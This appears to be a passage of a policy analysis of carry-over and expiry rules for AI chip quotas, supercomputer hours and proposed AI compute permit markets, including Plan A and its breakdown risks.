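The bureau used two rules to discourage companies from reserving quota they didn't need. Each application had to include a purchase order or similar contract for the chips, although the order could be conditional on the licence being approved. Licences for these chips generally lasted one year instead of the usual four, so a company could hold an unused approval for about a year unless the bureau agreed to a longer period or an extension.

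The effect of a lapsed licence on the country's remaining allowance is less certain. Suppose a company receives a licence for 300 million TPP and imports only 200 million before the licence expires. The country would have 590 million left if the bureau counted installed chips, but only 490 million if it counted every licence it had issued. The regulation describes the cap as an installed base but counts licences towards it. Unless the bureau corrected the total for lapsed licences, a company could have used up part of its country's cap without importing anything.

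The same problem affects chips that break. The preamble says they stop counting towards the country's cap, but a running total of licences doesn't fall when a chip fails. The bureau planned to track the caps through purchase orders, which record sales but not breakdowns.

### Small buyers started again each January

A small buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence. The limit covered deliveries from all exporters combined, and the buyer had to certify that it had not exceeded the limit. The bureau applied the limit to a parent company and its subsidiaries together, so a company could not increase its quota by setting up more subsidiaries.

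Unused quota did not carry over. A university that received 20 million TPP in 2025 lost the remaining 6.9 million on 31 December and started 2026 with a new quota of 26.9 million. It kept the chips it had already bought because the limit applied only to new deliveries. Over three years, a buyer that used its full quota every year could build up 80.7 million TPP, while one that skipped the first year could reach only 53.8 million.

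The yearly reset suits small organisations badly, because many would rather replace a whole cluster every few years than add a little each year. A university that wanted 50 million TPP could not have saved two years of quota for it. It would have had to apply for a licence under the country's cap or place two orders, one to arrive in December and the other in January. The rule as written allowed the two orders, which would have delivered almost two years' quota within a few weeks.

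The two-order route also shows that the reset did little to limit the size of a cluster. It did keep the amount a buyer could obtain at one time fairly small. That was presumably the purpose, since the bureau chose a quantity well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. If buyers had been allowed to carry over up to one year's quota, they could have obtained the same 53.8 million TPP without the rush at the end of December.

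### How a fixed ceiling loses relative value

The bureau based the operators' ceilings on its forecast of the clusters that developers would need to train the largest AI models. It set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind that forecast. The ceilings tripled between early 2025 and early 2026 and reached eight times their starting level in 2027. The country cap and the small buyer's quota did not grow:

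| | 2025 Q1 | 2026 Q1 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's ceiling (million TPP) | 633 | 1,899 | 5,064 |
| Country cap as a share of it | 125% | 42% | 16% |
| Small buyer's yearly quota as a share of it | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Under its cap, a country could therefore have a little more computing power than one approved operator in early 2025, but less than a sixth as much as that operator by 2027.

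The 12-month lag also implies roughly how large the bureau expected frontier clusters to be. A cluster for training the most advanced models would have had about 1,899 million TPP in early 2025, which is the operators' ceiling for a year later, and about 5,064 million in early 2026. The country cap equals 42% of the 2025 figure and 16% of the 2026 figure. If clusters kept growing at the same rate, the cap would equal about 6% of a frontier cluster in early 2027.

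Suppose a country uses 400 million TPP of its cap in 2025 and leaves 390 million for later. It legally keeps all of the unused part, but that part falls from 62% of an operator's ceiling in early 2025 to less than 8% in 2027. A country that wanted to train models close to the frontier would therefore have had good reason to use its cap at once.

Better chips do not solve this problem, because the cap is on computing power. A chip with twice the TPP uses up twice as much of the cap. Later chips may still cost less or use less electricity for the same TPP, which is a reason to wait.

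Relative decline matters more to some buyers than to others. A developer competing to build the best model needs a cluster roughly as large as its rivals'. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs only enough capacity for its patients, and 10 million TPP will process at least as many scans in 2027 as in 2025, possibly more if the software has become more efficient. For users like the hospital, a fixed cap that they can use at any time keeps most of its value.

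The decline was partly deliberate, because the bureau wanted the caps to encourage companies to apply for approval. The growing gap between the two limits made approval more attractive every quarter. But it left countries with a right to wait that was of little use to anyone who wanted to train large models.

The framework also set limits that grew with a company's total computing power. A company based in the United States or a partner country could seek approval to build data centres around the world as a "universal validated end user". It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company with 10 billion TPP could therefore install up to 700 million in Indonesia, or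 1.4 billion if it doubled its total.

A percentage limit of this kind has no expiry date and needs no forecast of cluster sizes. Its weakness is that a company can send more chips abroad by expanding at home, even if the receiving country has become no safer.

### Buying before the count begins

A quota that starts on a known date gives buyers a reason to stock up beforehand. Chinese technology companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in 2023, when they expected the United States to tighten its export controls. The United States did so that October. Demand for AI chips was also growing rapidly, so only part of those orders was stockpiling.

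The framework similarly rewarded early buyers, because chips exported before 2025 did not count towards a country's cap. If one country had imported 300 million TPP in 2024 and another none, each could still have received licences for 790 million, and the first would have ended up with 1,090 million.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with its main provisions until 15 May. According to the preamble, exports would count towards the caps from 13 January, so a country could not enlarge its total by importing in the meantime. But the regulation itself counted only licensed chips, and many countries had not needed licences before the rule. Read literally, it would not have counted chips that reached those countries without a licence before 15 May.

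The framework's caps also limited chips in storage much less tightly than chips in use. An exception meant to protect supply chains let private companies receive chips for development, manufacturing or storage before sending them on to the final customer. These chips did not count towards country caps, though companies had to account for them at least every six months. The exception did not allow anyone to train AI models on them, but a distributor could have kept a large stock close to its customers and delivered it as soon as they received licences.

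### How the quotas ended and what replaced them

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to replace it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the framework remained in effect until the department completed a formal rescission, although many people had taken the announcement as the end of the rule. The department wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF version that it had "initiated" one.

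The audit office also concluded that the decision not to enforce the framework was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. The department disagreed, arguing that it had only described how it would use its discretion.

A replacement took a long time. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a final rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. In mid-2026, the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and the bureau was still not enforcing it, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

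The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the framework on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinded the implementing regulations and confirmed that the bureau had never enforced them. No country ever reached its cap, and no operator had to decide whether to save unused quota for a later quarter. The examples above are therefore based on the text of the rule rather than on observed behaviour.

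The new rule has no three-year caps for countries. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. A licence is also required for chips going to data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, at a single data centre or across several linked ones. The law firm adds that the bureau kept two parts of the old framework, including the exception for manufacturing and storage.

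The threshold applies to the computing power a data centre provides, with no yearly allocation, so a data centre that provides 5 million TPP to Chinese customers this year cannot save the unused 7 million and provide 19 million next year without a licence. Like the old country cap, the threshold will shrink relative to frontier clusters unless the bureau raises it.

The government had also adopted a percentage limit for direct sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the bureau would refuse export licenses for certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. One condition, as published in the Federal Register, is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States.

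If a manufacturer has shipped 200,000 chips of one model to American customers and 60,000 to China, it can ship another 40,000 to China. Shipping 100,000 more in the United States would raise that allowance to 90,000. Unused allowance appears to carry over, because the condition compares total shipments and mentions no year. But the allowance grows only while American customers keep buying that model. Once they move to a newer chip, the manufacturer can use only what remains of the allowance for the old one.

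### Hours on public supercomputers

Public supercomputing centres ration machine time, usually in hours and for a year at a time. Unused machine time can't be stored, so a centre that lets a project carry over an hour has to provide it from next year's machine time.

Suppose a centre can supply 100 million hours a year and awards all of them. Projects use 80 million and carry over the other 20 million. If the centre awards another 100 million the following year, projects will be entitled to 120 million hours when the machine can supply only 100 million, and some will still be in the queue when their time runs out. The centre can avoid this by awarding only 80 million new hours, but then new projects get less time because earlier ones were delayed. European governments faced the same choice over leftover allowances in 2007.

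If unused hours lapse, they don't take up machine time the next year, but projects have a reason to rush to use them before the year ends. A research group with 2 million hours left in December loses nothing by running calculations of little value, and these may delay a group with urgent work.

Centres can reduce this waste by taking back hours earlier. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, which serves researchers funded by the US Department of Energy, can reduce the awards of projects that use their time too slowly. If a project with 10 million hours has used only 1 million by the middle of the year, the centre can give some of the unused hours to a group that is ready to run. This works better than expiry in December because the machine still has time to supply the hours. But it can penalise a project that planned to do most of its computing in the autumn, so the centre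 needs to know something about each project's schedule.

Computing centres can also give extensions to projects with a good reason for delay. ACCESS, a US programme that shares out time on research computers, lets projects apply for more time to use what they have been awarded. A centre can fit the delayed hours into next year's schedule if only a few projects receive a few extra months, but if most projects do, the extension becomes general carry-over and the queue grows.

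## How carry-over rules would work in a market for AI compute permits

Three proposals from 2026 would let AI companies trade the right to use or build computing power. One of them lets companies save unused permits but does not work out how that would affect prices or later use. No government has run such a market, so most of this section is inference from the proposals and from emissions trading. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is cited.

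### The three proposals

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to make AI more energy-efficient and help universities and small companies compete. They would cap inference, which is the running of trained models for customers. They would leave training alone, because they fear that a cap on all computation would harm research. Each year a regulator would give large AI companies free allowances in units of power, using a formula from carbon markets:

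A = O × B × C

A is the number of allowances a company receives. O is its output in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can lower, for example to punish monopolistic behaviour. A company that uses less power per FLOP than the benchmark can sell its spare allowances or save them for future years. Bornstein and Bedi put no limit on how many it may save or for how long.

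In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, cap their total computation in each period and issue the permits. Independent evaluations would determine how many permits a developer needs per unit of computation, so better safeguards would lower the cost of a run. Christoph does not address what happens to unused permits when a period ends.

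Risk weighting complicates carry-over because a saved permit can cover more computation in a later period. Suppose a developer has permits for a nominal 10²⁶ FLOP but must surrender two for each unit of computation, so it can train with only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It saves the permits, improves its safeguards and later needs only half a permit per unit. The same permits then cover 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times as much. Carry-over would therefore reward developers for making their systems safer before a large run, but computation in the later period could rise by much more than the nominal amount of the saved permits.

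The third proposal is part of "Plan A", a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, in its announcement, *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The economy still grows so fast in the 2030s that governments limit the growth of computing power and robots with a cap-and-trade scheme. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that governments distribute the revenue to citizens and that the scheme is not one of the plan's core principles.

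Accounts of the plan give different growth rates because they measure different things:

| What grows | Rate |
|---|---|
| The economy, according to Kokotajlo | About one doubling a year |
| Total production of robots and compute, in the scenario's text | At most fourfold a year |
| The stock of compute, in the plan's supplement | About fivefold a year in 2030–2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold in 2034–2040 |

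The scenario also gives the United States a cap of 5 billion "H100-equivalents" for 2032. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines this unit as AI computing power converted into Nvidia H100 chips. It projected a world total of 100 million by December 2027, so the American cap would be 50 times that. Kokotajlo's account of the scheme includes no rule for unused permits.

### What a one-year model leaves out

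Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company uses less computation when it has to pay for allowances. In their model, more computation gives better results but costs money. If a company uses x FLOP, its loss (a measure of its models' errors) is 1/xᵏ, where k describes how quickly errors fall. With a running cost of a per FLOP and an allowance price of b per FLOP, its best choice is:

Without the scheme: x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

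With the scheme: x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The second amount is smaller whenever b is above zero. But Bornstein and Bedi assume the price instead of deriving it from supply and demand, and they leave out banking because their model covers a single year. A surplus of expiring permits can push the price to zero, as it did in the EU in 2007. The two formulas then give the same amount, so the scheme saves no computation.

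Extending the model to two years shows how much this matters. Suppose all companies are alike, k is 1 and a is 0.01, so each company would use 10 units a year if allowances were free. The regulator issues 12 per company in year one and 6 in year two, and interest is zero:

| Rule | Use per company | Allowance price, as a share of running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unused allowances expire | 10, then 6 | 0%, then 178% |
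| Companies may save them | 9, then 9 | 23% in both years |

As in the earlier carbon example, banking steadies the price but raises total use, here from 16 units to 18.

Two features of Bornstein and Bedi's scheme would make a bank of allowances larger than it looks. The allowances count power, so one saved until chips need half as much power per FLOP will cover twice as many FLOP. This would weaken a cap meant to limit computation, though it does no harm if the aim is to save energy. The formula also gives companies more allowances as their output grows, so the total is not fixed in advance and saved allowances would add to a growing supply.

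### Ceilings that leave nothing to save

A treaty could instead forbid any training run above a fixed size, say 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not earn the right to exceed the limit next time. This rule would create no surplus to carry over, so the treaty would not need an expiry date for unused permits.

Such a treaty is simpler to run than a permit market because governments do not have to allocate permits or predict demand. But it does not limit the number of runs, so a company with enough chips could do a hundred runs just below the ceiling. A developer with a valuable use for a larger run also cannot buy the right to one.

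Plan A includes both tradable permits and a limit on AI capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a limit that the United States and China raise at the same time and by the same amount. A company whose models stay below the limit in 2032 can't go above it in 2033 to make up the difference.

### Computation used, chips owned and chips built

The effect of carry-over depends on what a permit covers. If it covers an amount of computation, a company uses it up by running its chips, much as a power station uses up a carbon allowance by burning coal. Saved permits then allow computation in a later year to exceed that year's cap. But a company can't save idle chip time, so it needs extra chips later to use its saved permits.

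Under a limit on chips owned, like the US ceilings for approved operators, a company can fill unused room later but can never exceed the current ceiling.

A permit to build chips falls between the two. The manufacturer uses it once, but the chip may run for years. Suppose a government issues permits for 1 million chips at the start of each year for five years, and no chip fails. The table compares a manufacturer that builds every year with one that waits until year five:

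| | Chips by year five | Chip-years of computing over the five years |
|---|---|---|
| Builds every year | 5 million | 15 million |
| Waits, with full carry-over | 5 million | 5 million |
| Waits, but unused permits expire | 1 million | 1 million |

Full carry-over allows many chips to arrive at once, but it cannot take the stock of chips above what the government has permitted in total. Expiry leaves fewer chips if manufacturers let permits lapse, but they may build early to avoid losing permits. The government would then have more chips to monitor in the first four years than with carry-over.

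Plan A might also need a cap on ordinary consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan suggests cap-and-trade, redesigned chips that cannot train AI, or both, if production seems likely to reach about twice today's level. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Under a cap, phone and laptop makers would have the same choice between building early and saving permits.

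### Saved permits and stored chips

A company preparing for future scarcity could save permits or buy chips and store them, but chips lose value as newer ones appear. Astral Codex Ten puts the price of an H100 at $40,000 and the yearly fall in chip prices per FLOP at 30%. At that rate, computing power that costs $40,000 today would cost about $9,600 in four years. A company that stored an H100 for four years would have tied up its money and lost about three-quarters of the chip's replacement value, even if the chip still worked.

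A saved FLOP permit doesn't become outdated as chips improve, because its owner can use it on the newest chips. Better algorithms can also make it more useful. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves each year, a permit for 10²⁶ FLOP saved for four years will be enough to train a model that would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start.

Better algorithms make both saved permits and old chips more useful, so the old chip's disadvantage comes from newer hardware. Astral Codex Ten also reports that the price of AI output per token (a piece of text about as long as a short word) falls by 98% a year. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of this. The rest presumably comes from better software, smaller models and lower profit margins, so the figure does not measure algorithmic progress alone.

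A government can cancel permits or change what they cover, and a permit is useless to a company that cannot get chips. A company that doubts the agreement will last therefore has a reason to store chips, even though they lose value over time.

### Four years of unused permits

Suppose a company receives permits for 10²⁶ FLOP a year and uses none for four years. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed it would perform about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The last column shows how many H100s the company would need to use all its permits in year five:

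| Carry-over rule | Permits available in year five (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full carry-over | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 |
| Permits expire each year | 10²⁶ | 8,000 |
| Carry over at most half a year's entitlement | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 12,000 |
| Halve the saved balance each year | About 1.94 × 10²⁶ | 15,500 |

Under the halving rule, the company carries permits for 0.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into year two. It receives another 10²⁶ that year and carries half the total, 0.75 × 10²⁶, into year three. It then carries 0.875 × 10²⁶ into year four and 0.9375 × 10²⁶ into year five. However long the company waits, it always carries over less than one year's entitlement, so it can never hold permits for more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

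If algorithms improve as quickly as in the earlier example, so that a given result takes half as much computation each year, halving a balance of saved permits each year also keeps its usefulness roughly constant. But the regulator would have to estimate the rate of improvement, and many companies would rather use their permits immediately than lose half of them each year.

A carry-over limit of half a year's entitlement is easier to plan around. The company knows from the start that it can move one delayed run into the next year, and the regulator knows the maximum computation it may have to handle. But the rule treats a company that waits four years the same as one that waits six months.

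The number of chips a company has also limits how many saved permits it can use in a year. A company with 8,000 H100s could not use five years' permits in one year, even if the rules allowed it. It would have to buy or rent 32,000 more, and a regulator that tracks chips would probably notice. This protection is weaker when companies can rent chips easily, because a sudden increase at one company may not change the total number of chips.

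### Carry-over under a growing cap

Emission caps usually fall, so a saved allowance becomes a larger share of each new year's supply. A compute cap may grow, which would make a saved permit a smaller share. If a company's entitlement starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and quadruples each year, it receives 256 × 10²⁶ FLOP in year five. Its permits from the first four years add up to 85 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of that amount.

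In general, if a cap grows by a factor g each year, all earlier permits together come to no more than 1/(g − 1) of the current year's. The share depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth of the cap | All earlier permits, as a share of this year's |
|---|---|
| Fivefold | At most 25% |
| Fourfold | At most 33% |
| Twofold | At most 100% |
| 1.26-fold | At most 386% |

The fastest and slowest rates match those in Plan A's supplement, which describe the stock of compute rather than yearly permits. If yearly permits grew at the same rates, carry-over would make little difference in the early 2030s but could matter a great deal later. A rule written for years of fast growth might therefore need to change once growth slowed.

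When the cap grows quickly, borrowing can increase a company's computation in a given year much more than banking can. If entitlements quadruple each year, a company that borrows a quarter of next year's can double its computation this year, while one that banked all of last year's can increase it by only 25%. A developer in a race would also rather compute early, so a regulator that wants to avoid sudden increases has more reason to forbid borrowing than to restrict banking.

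Companies may not want to save permits. As in carbon markets, saving is profitable only if they expect the permit price to rise faster than the interest rate. If the cap quadruples while demand for computation triples, permits become cheaper. Companies would save them only if they expected demand to grow faster than the cap.

### Where the carbon analogy fails

Climate damage depends mainly on cumulative emissions, so regulators can let firms choose when to emit. The danger from AI may instead depend on the largest training run, or on a sudden rise in how much computation AI systems use. Christoph accepts that computation is not itself the harm and would combine permits with evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses.

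A company could train five models over five years, using 10²⁶ FLOP for each, or save its permits and use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a single model. Both plans use the same total computation, so a cap on the total would limit them equally. The single model creates more danger if the danger comes mainly from models far more capable than earlier ones, but the five smaller models may create more if it comes from the number of powerful models in circulation.

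Carrying over compute permits also raises a problem that carbon allowances don't have, because the danger of a given amount of computation can change over time. Astral Codex Ten warns that, as chips and algorithms improve, an AI that takes a data centre the size of a city to train today may later need only university-scale hardware. A permit issued in 2030 and used in 2034 could therefore be used to train a more dangerous model than its issuer expected.

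The smog markets in the eastern United States are a closer comparison for training permits than the carbon market is, because the timing of emissions mattered in those markets, as the timing of compute use does in training. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme is more like the carbon market, because it aims to reduce the electricity use and emissions of AI services, and moving a kilowatt-hour from one year to the next changes little.

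Expiry alone would not prevent a very large run, because companies can also buy permits. If 20 developers each receive 10²⁶ FLOP a year and one buys all the permits, it can train a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in one year. That is four times the compute it would have if it saved its own permits for five years. A regulator worried about the largest run therefore needs a separate limit per run, whatever it decides about carry-over.

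With a limit of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP per run, a company with five years of saved permits could do two runs at the limit and one of half that size. Carry-over would then affect the number of runs but not the size of the largest. The limit would have to apply to all the computation that goes into a model, including further training in later years. Otherwise a company could train a model up to the limit in December and continue training it in January.

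A limit per run does not prevent a sudden rise in computation spread over many tasks, such as thousands of AI systems doing research at once. 80,000 Hours lists a policy that would address this danger more directly by requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Carry-over could defeat such a rule. If a company used only 10% for research in each of four years and could save the unused 10%, it could use 60% in the fifth. A limit on the speed of research would therefore have to apply monthly or quarterly, without carry-over.

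### If an agreement breaks down

Countries that stop observing an international agreement will also stop honouring its permits, and the number of chips they have will matter instead. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that Plan A could make such a breakdown much more dangerous. The plan holds back AI software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

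The fear is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors ever faster. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes this process about five times as fast. By that estimate, the process would run 25 times as fast if the agreement failed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040. A year of progress could take two weeks in the first case and about a day in the second. This would leave other countries very little time to respond, and each country might be tempted to start an intelligence explosion before its rivals did.

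Plan A's main answer is to destroy the new computing power if the agreement fails, which would return countries to roughly where they started. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without attacking its rival's territory. Each side's chips would also need regular electronic permission from the other to keep running.

Forethought doubts that this would work reliably. Inspectors might take days to detect cheating, and the cheating country might defend its data centres or copy its AI models elsewhere before the centres were destroyed. The other country might also hesitate, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

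Another reply, from a reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that compute is not the only input to progress. If an experiment takes a week, researchers must wait a week for the result, however many chips they have. This is a good reason to treat the 600-fold figure as an upper estimate. The concern remains because some research needs few slow experiments, and even a tenfold increase in speed would shorten a year of research to about five weeks.

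More compute may also make AI safer while the agreement lasts. Forethought says developers with plenty of chips can use large models whose written reasoning people can read, instead of smaller, more efficient models whose reasoning people cannot follow. Kokotajlo hopes the extra years will let researchers solve problems they would not have time for in a race. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would find it hard to destroy them.

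Unlimited carry-over is safer than expiry with respect to this danger, because fewer chips will exist if an agreement fails. Manufacturers have a reason to build at once if their permits to build chips will expire, but some will wait if they can save the permits.

The effect is probably small compared with the growth of the cap. If expiry led manufacturers to have twice as many chips in place when the agreement failed, an intelligence explosion would be about 1.6 times as fast, on the AI Futures Project's estimate. The growth the plan permits up to 2033 would already have made it 25 times as fast.

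A cap on computation alone would not remove this danger. Companies could buy unlimited chips and keep most of them idle, and only the agreement would stop them from switching them all on. Governments that fear the agreement will break down therefore need to count chips as well as FLOP.

### Rushes to use expiring permits

A company with permits that are about to expire will use them for anything worth more than the electricity and chip time. This happened much less in the EU carbon market, because a cement plant gains nothing from emitting a tonne of CO2 unless it can sell the cement. An AI developer can nearly always find another experiment to run or a model to train longer. Fewer compute permits would therefore expire unused, and the regulator could not count on expiry to reduce computation in the way that expiry reduced later emissions in Europe.

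The supply of chips would limit a last-minute rush. Suppose the company with 8,000 H100s reaches 1 December with permits for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could use less than a third of them by the end of the month with its own chips, and would need about 29,000 chips to use them all. If many companies were in the same position, rental prices would rise and some permits would expire anyway. Companies that expected this would start earlier, so the rush might spread over the autumn.

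A rush to use expiring permits could also make training less safe. Under Christoph's proposal, a developer still waiting for an evaluation in December might begin a run with weaker safeguards to avoid losing costly permits. Letting developers carry over a few months' permits would remove much of that pressure. The regulator could also stagger the expiry dates, as Los Angeles did, so that companies do not all compete for chips in the same month.

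### Hoarding to exclude rivals

Few firms in the EU carbon market could gain by keeping allowances from a competitor, because firms from many industries used the same allowances. Bornstein and Bedi describe the market for the most advanced AI as an oligopoly. With only a handful of developers, one that holds permits it does not need may slow its rivals enough to justify the expense.

Carry-over makes it cheaper for a developer to keep permits off the market. Suppose a government auctions $10 billion of compute permits each year and a developer wants to buy and withhold 30% of them. If permits expire, the developer loses $3 billion a year, or $15 billion over five years. If permits stay valid, it still has to buy $3 billion of new ones each year, but it keeps them all and can sell them later. Assuming that it eventually sells at the same price, its only cost is interest on the permits it holds.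 At 5%, ignoring compounding, that is $150 million in the first year and $750 million in the fifth, for a five-year total of $2.25 billion.

The developer might not recover its money, because selling that many banked permits would lower the price. If the cap grew fourfold each year, the strategy would also become much more expensive, because the developer would have to buy four times as many permits each year to withhold the same share. But even if permits expired, a rich company could keep them from its rivals just as well by buying them and using them for computation of little value, which is harder to recognise as hoarding.

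Bornstein and Bedi's adjustment factor, C, offers a partial remedy. A regulator could set C at 0.5 for a company that abuses its position, which would halve its free allocation. But a company that needs 100 allowances a year, receives 50 and has saved 200 could maintain its compute use for four years. The penalty would work faster if the regulator could also reduce the saved balance.

Korea and China tie the number of permits a firm can carry over to its net sales of permits. A similar rule would push an AI company to sell permits, but with only a few developers, it may find few buyers, and they would be its direct competitors. Limiting the share of all valid permits that one corporate group may hold would more directly address the risk of competitors being shut out. To work, the limit would have to cover permits held by subsidiaries or by others on the group's behalf, while still letting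 a developer save for one large, legitimate run.
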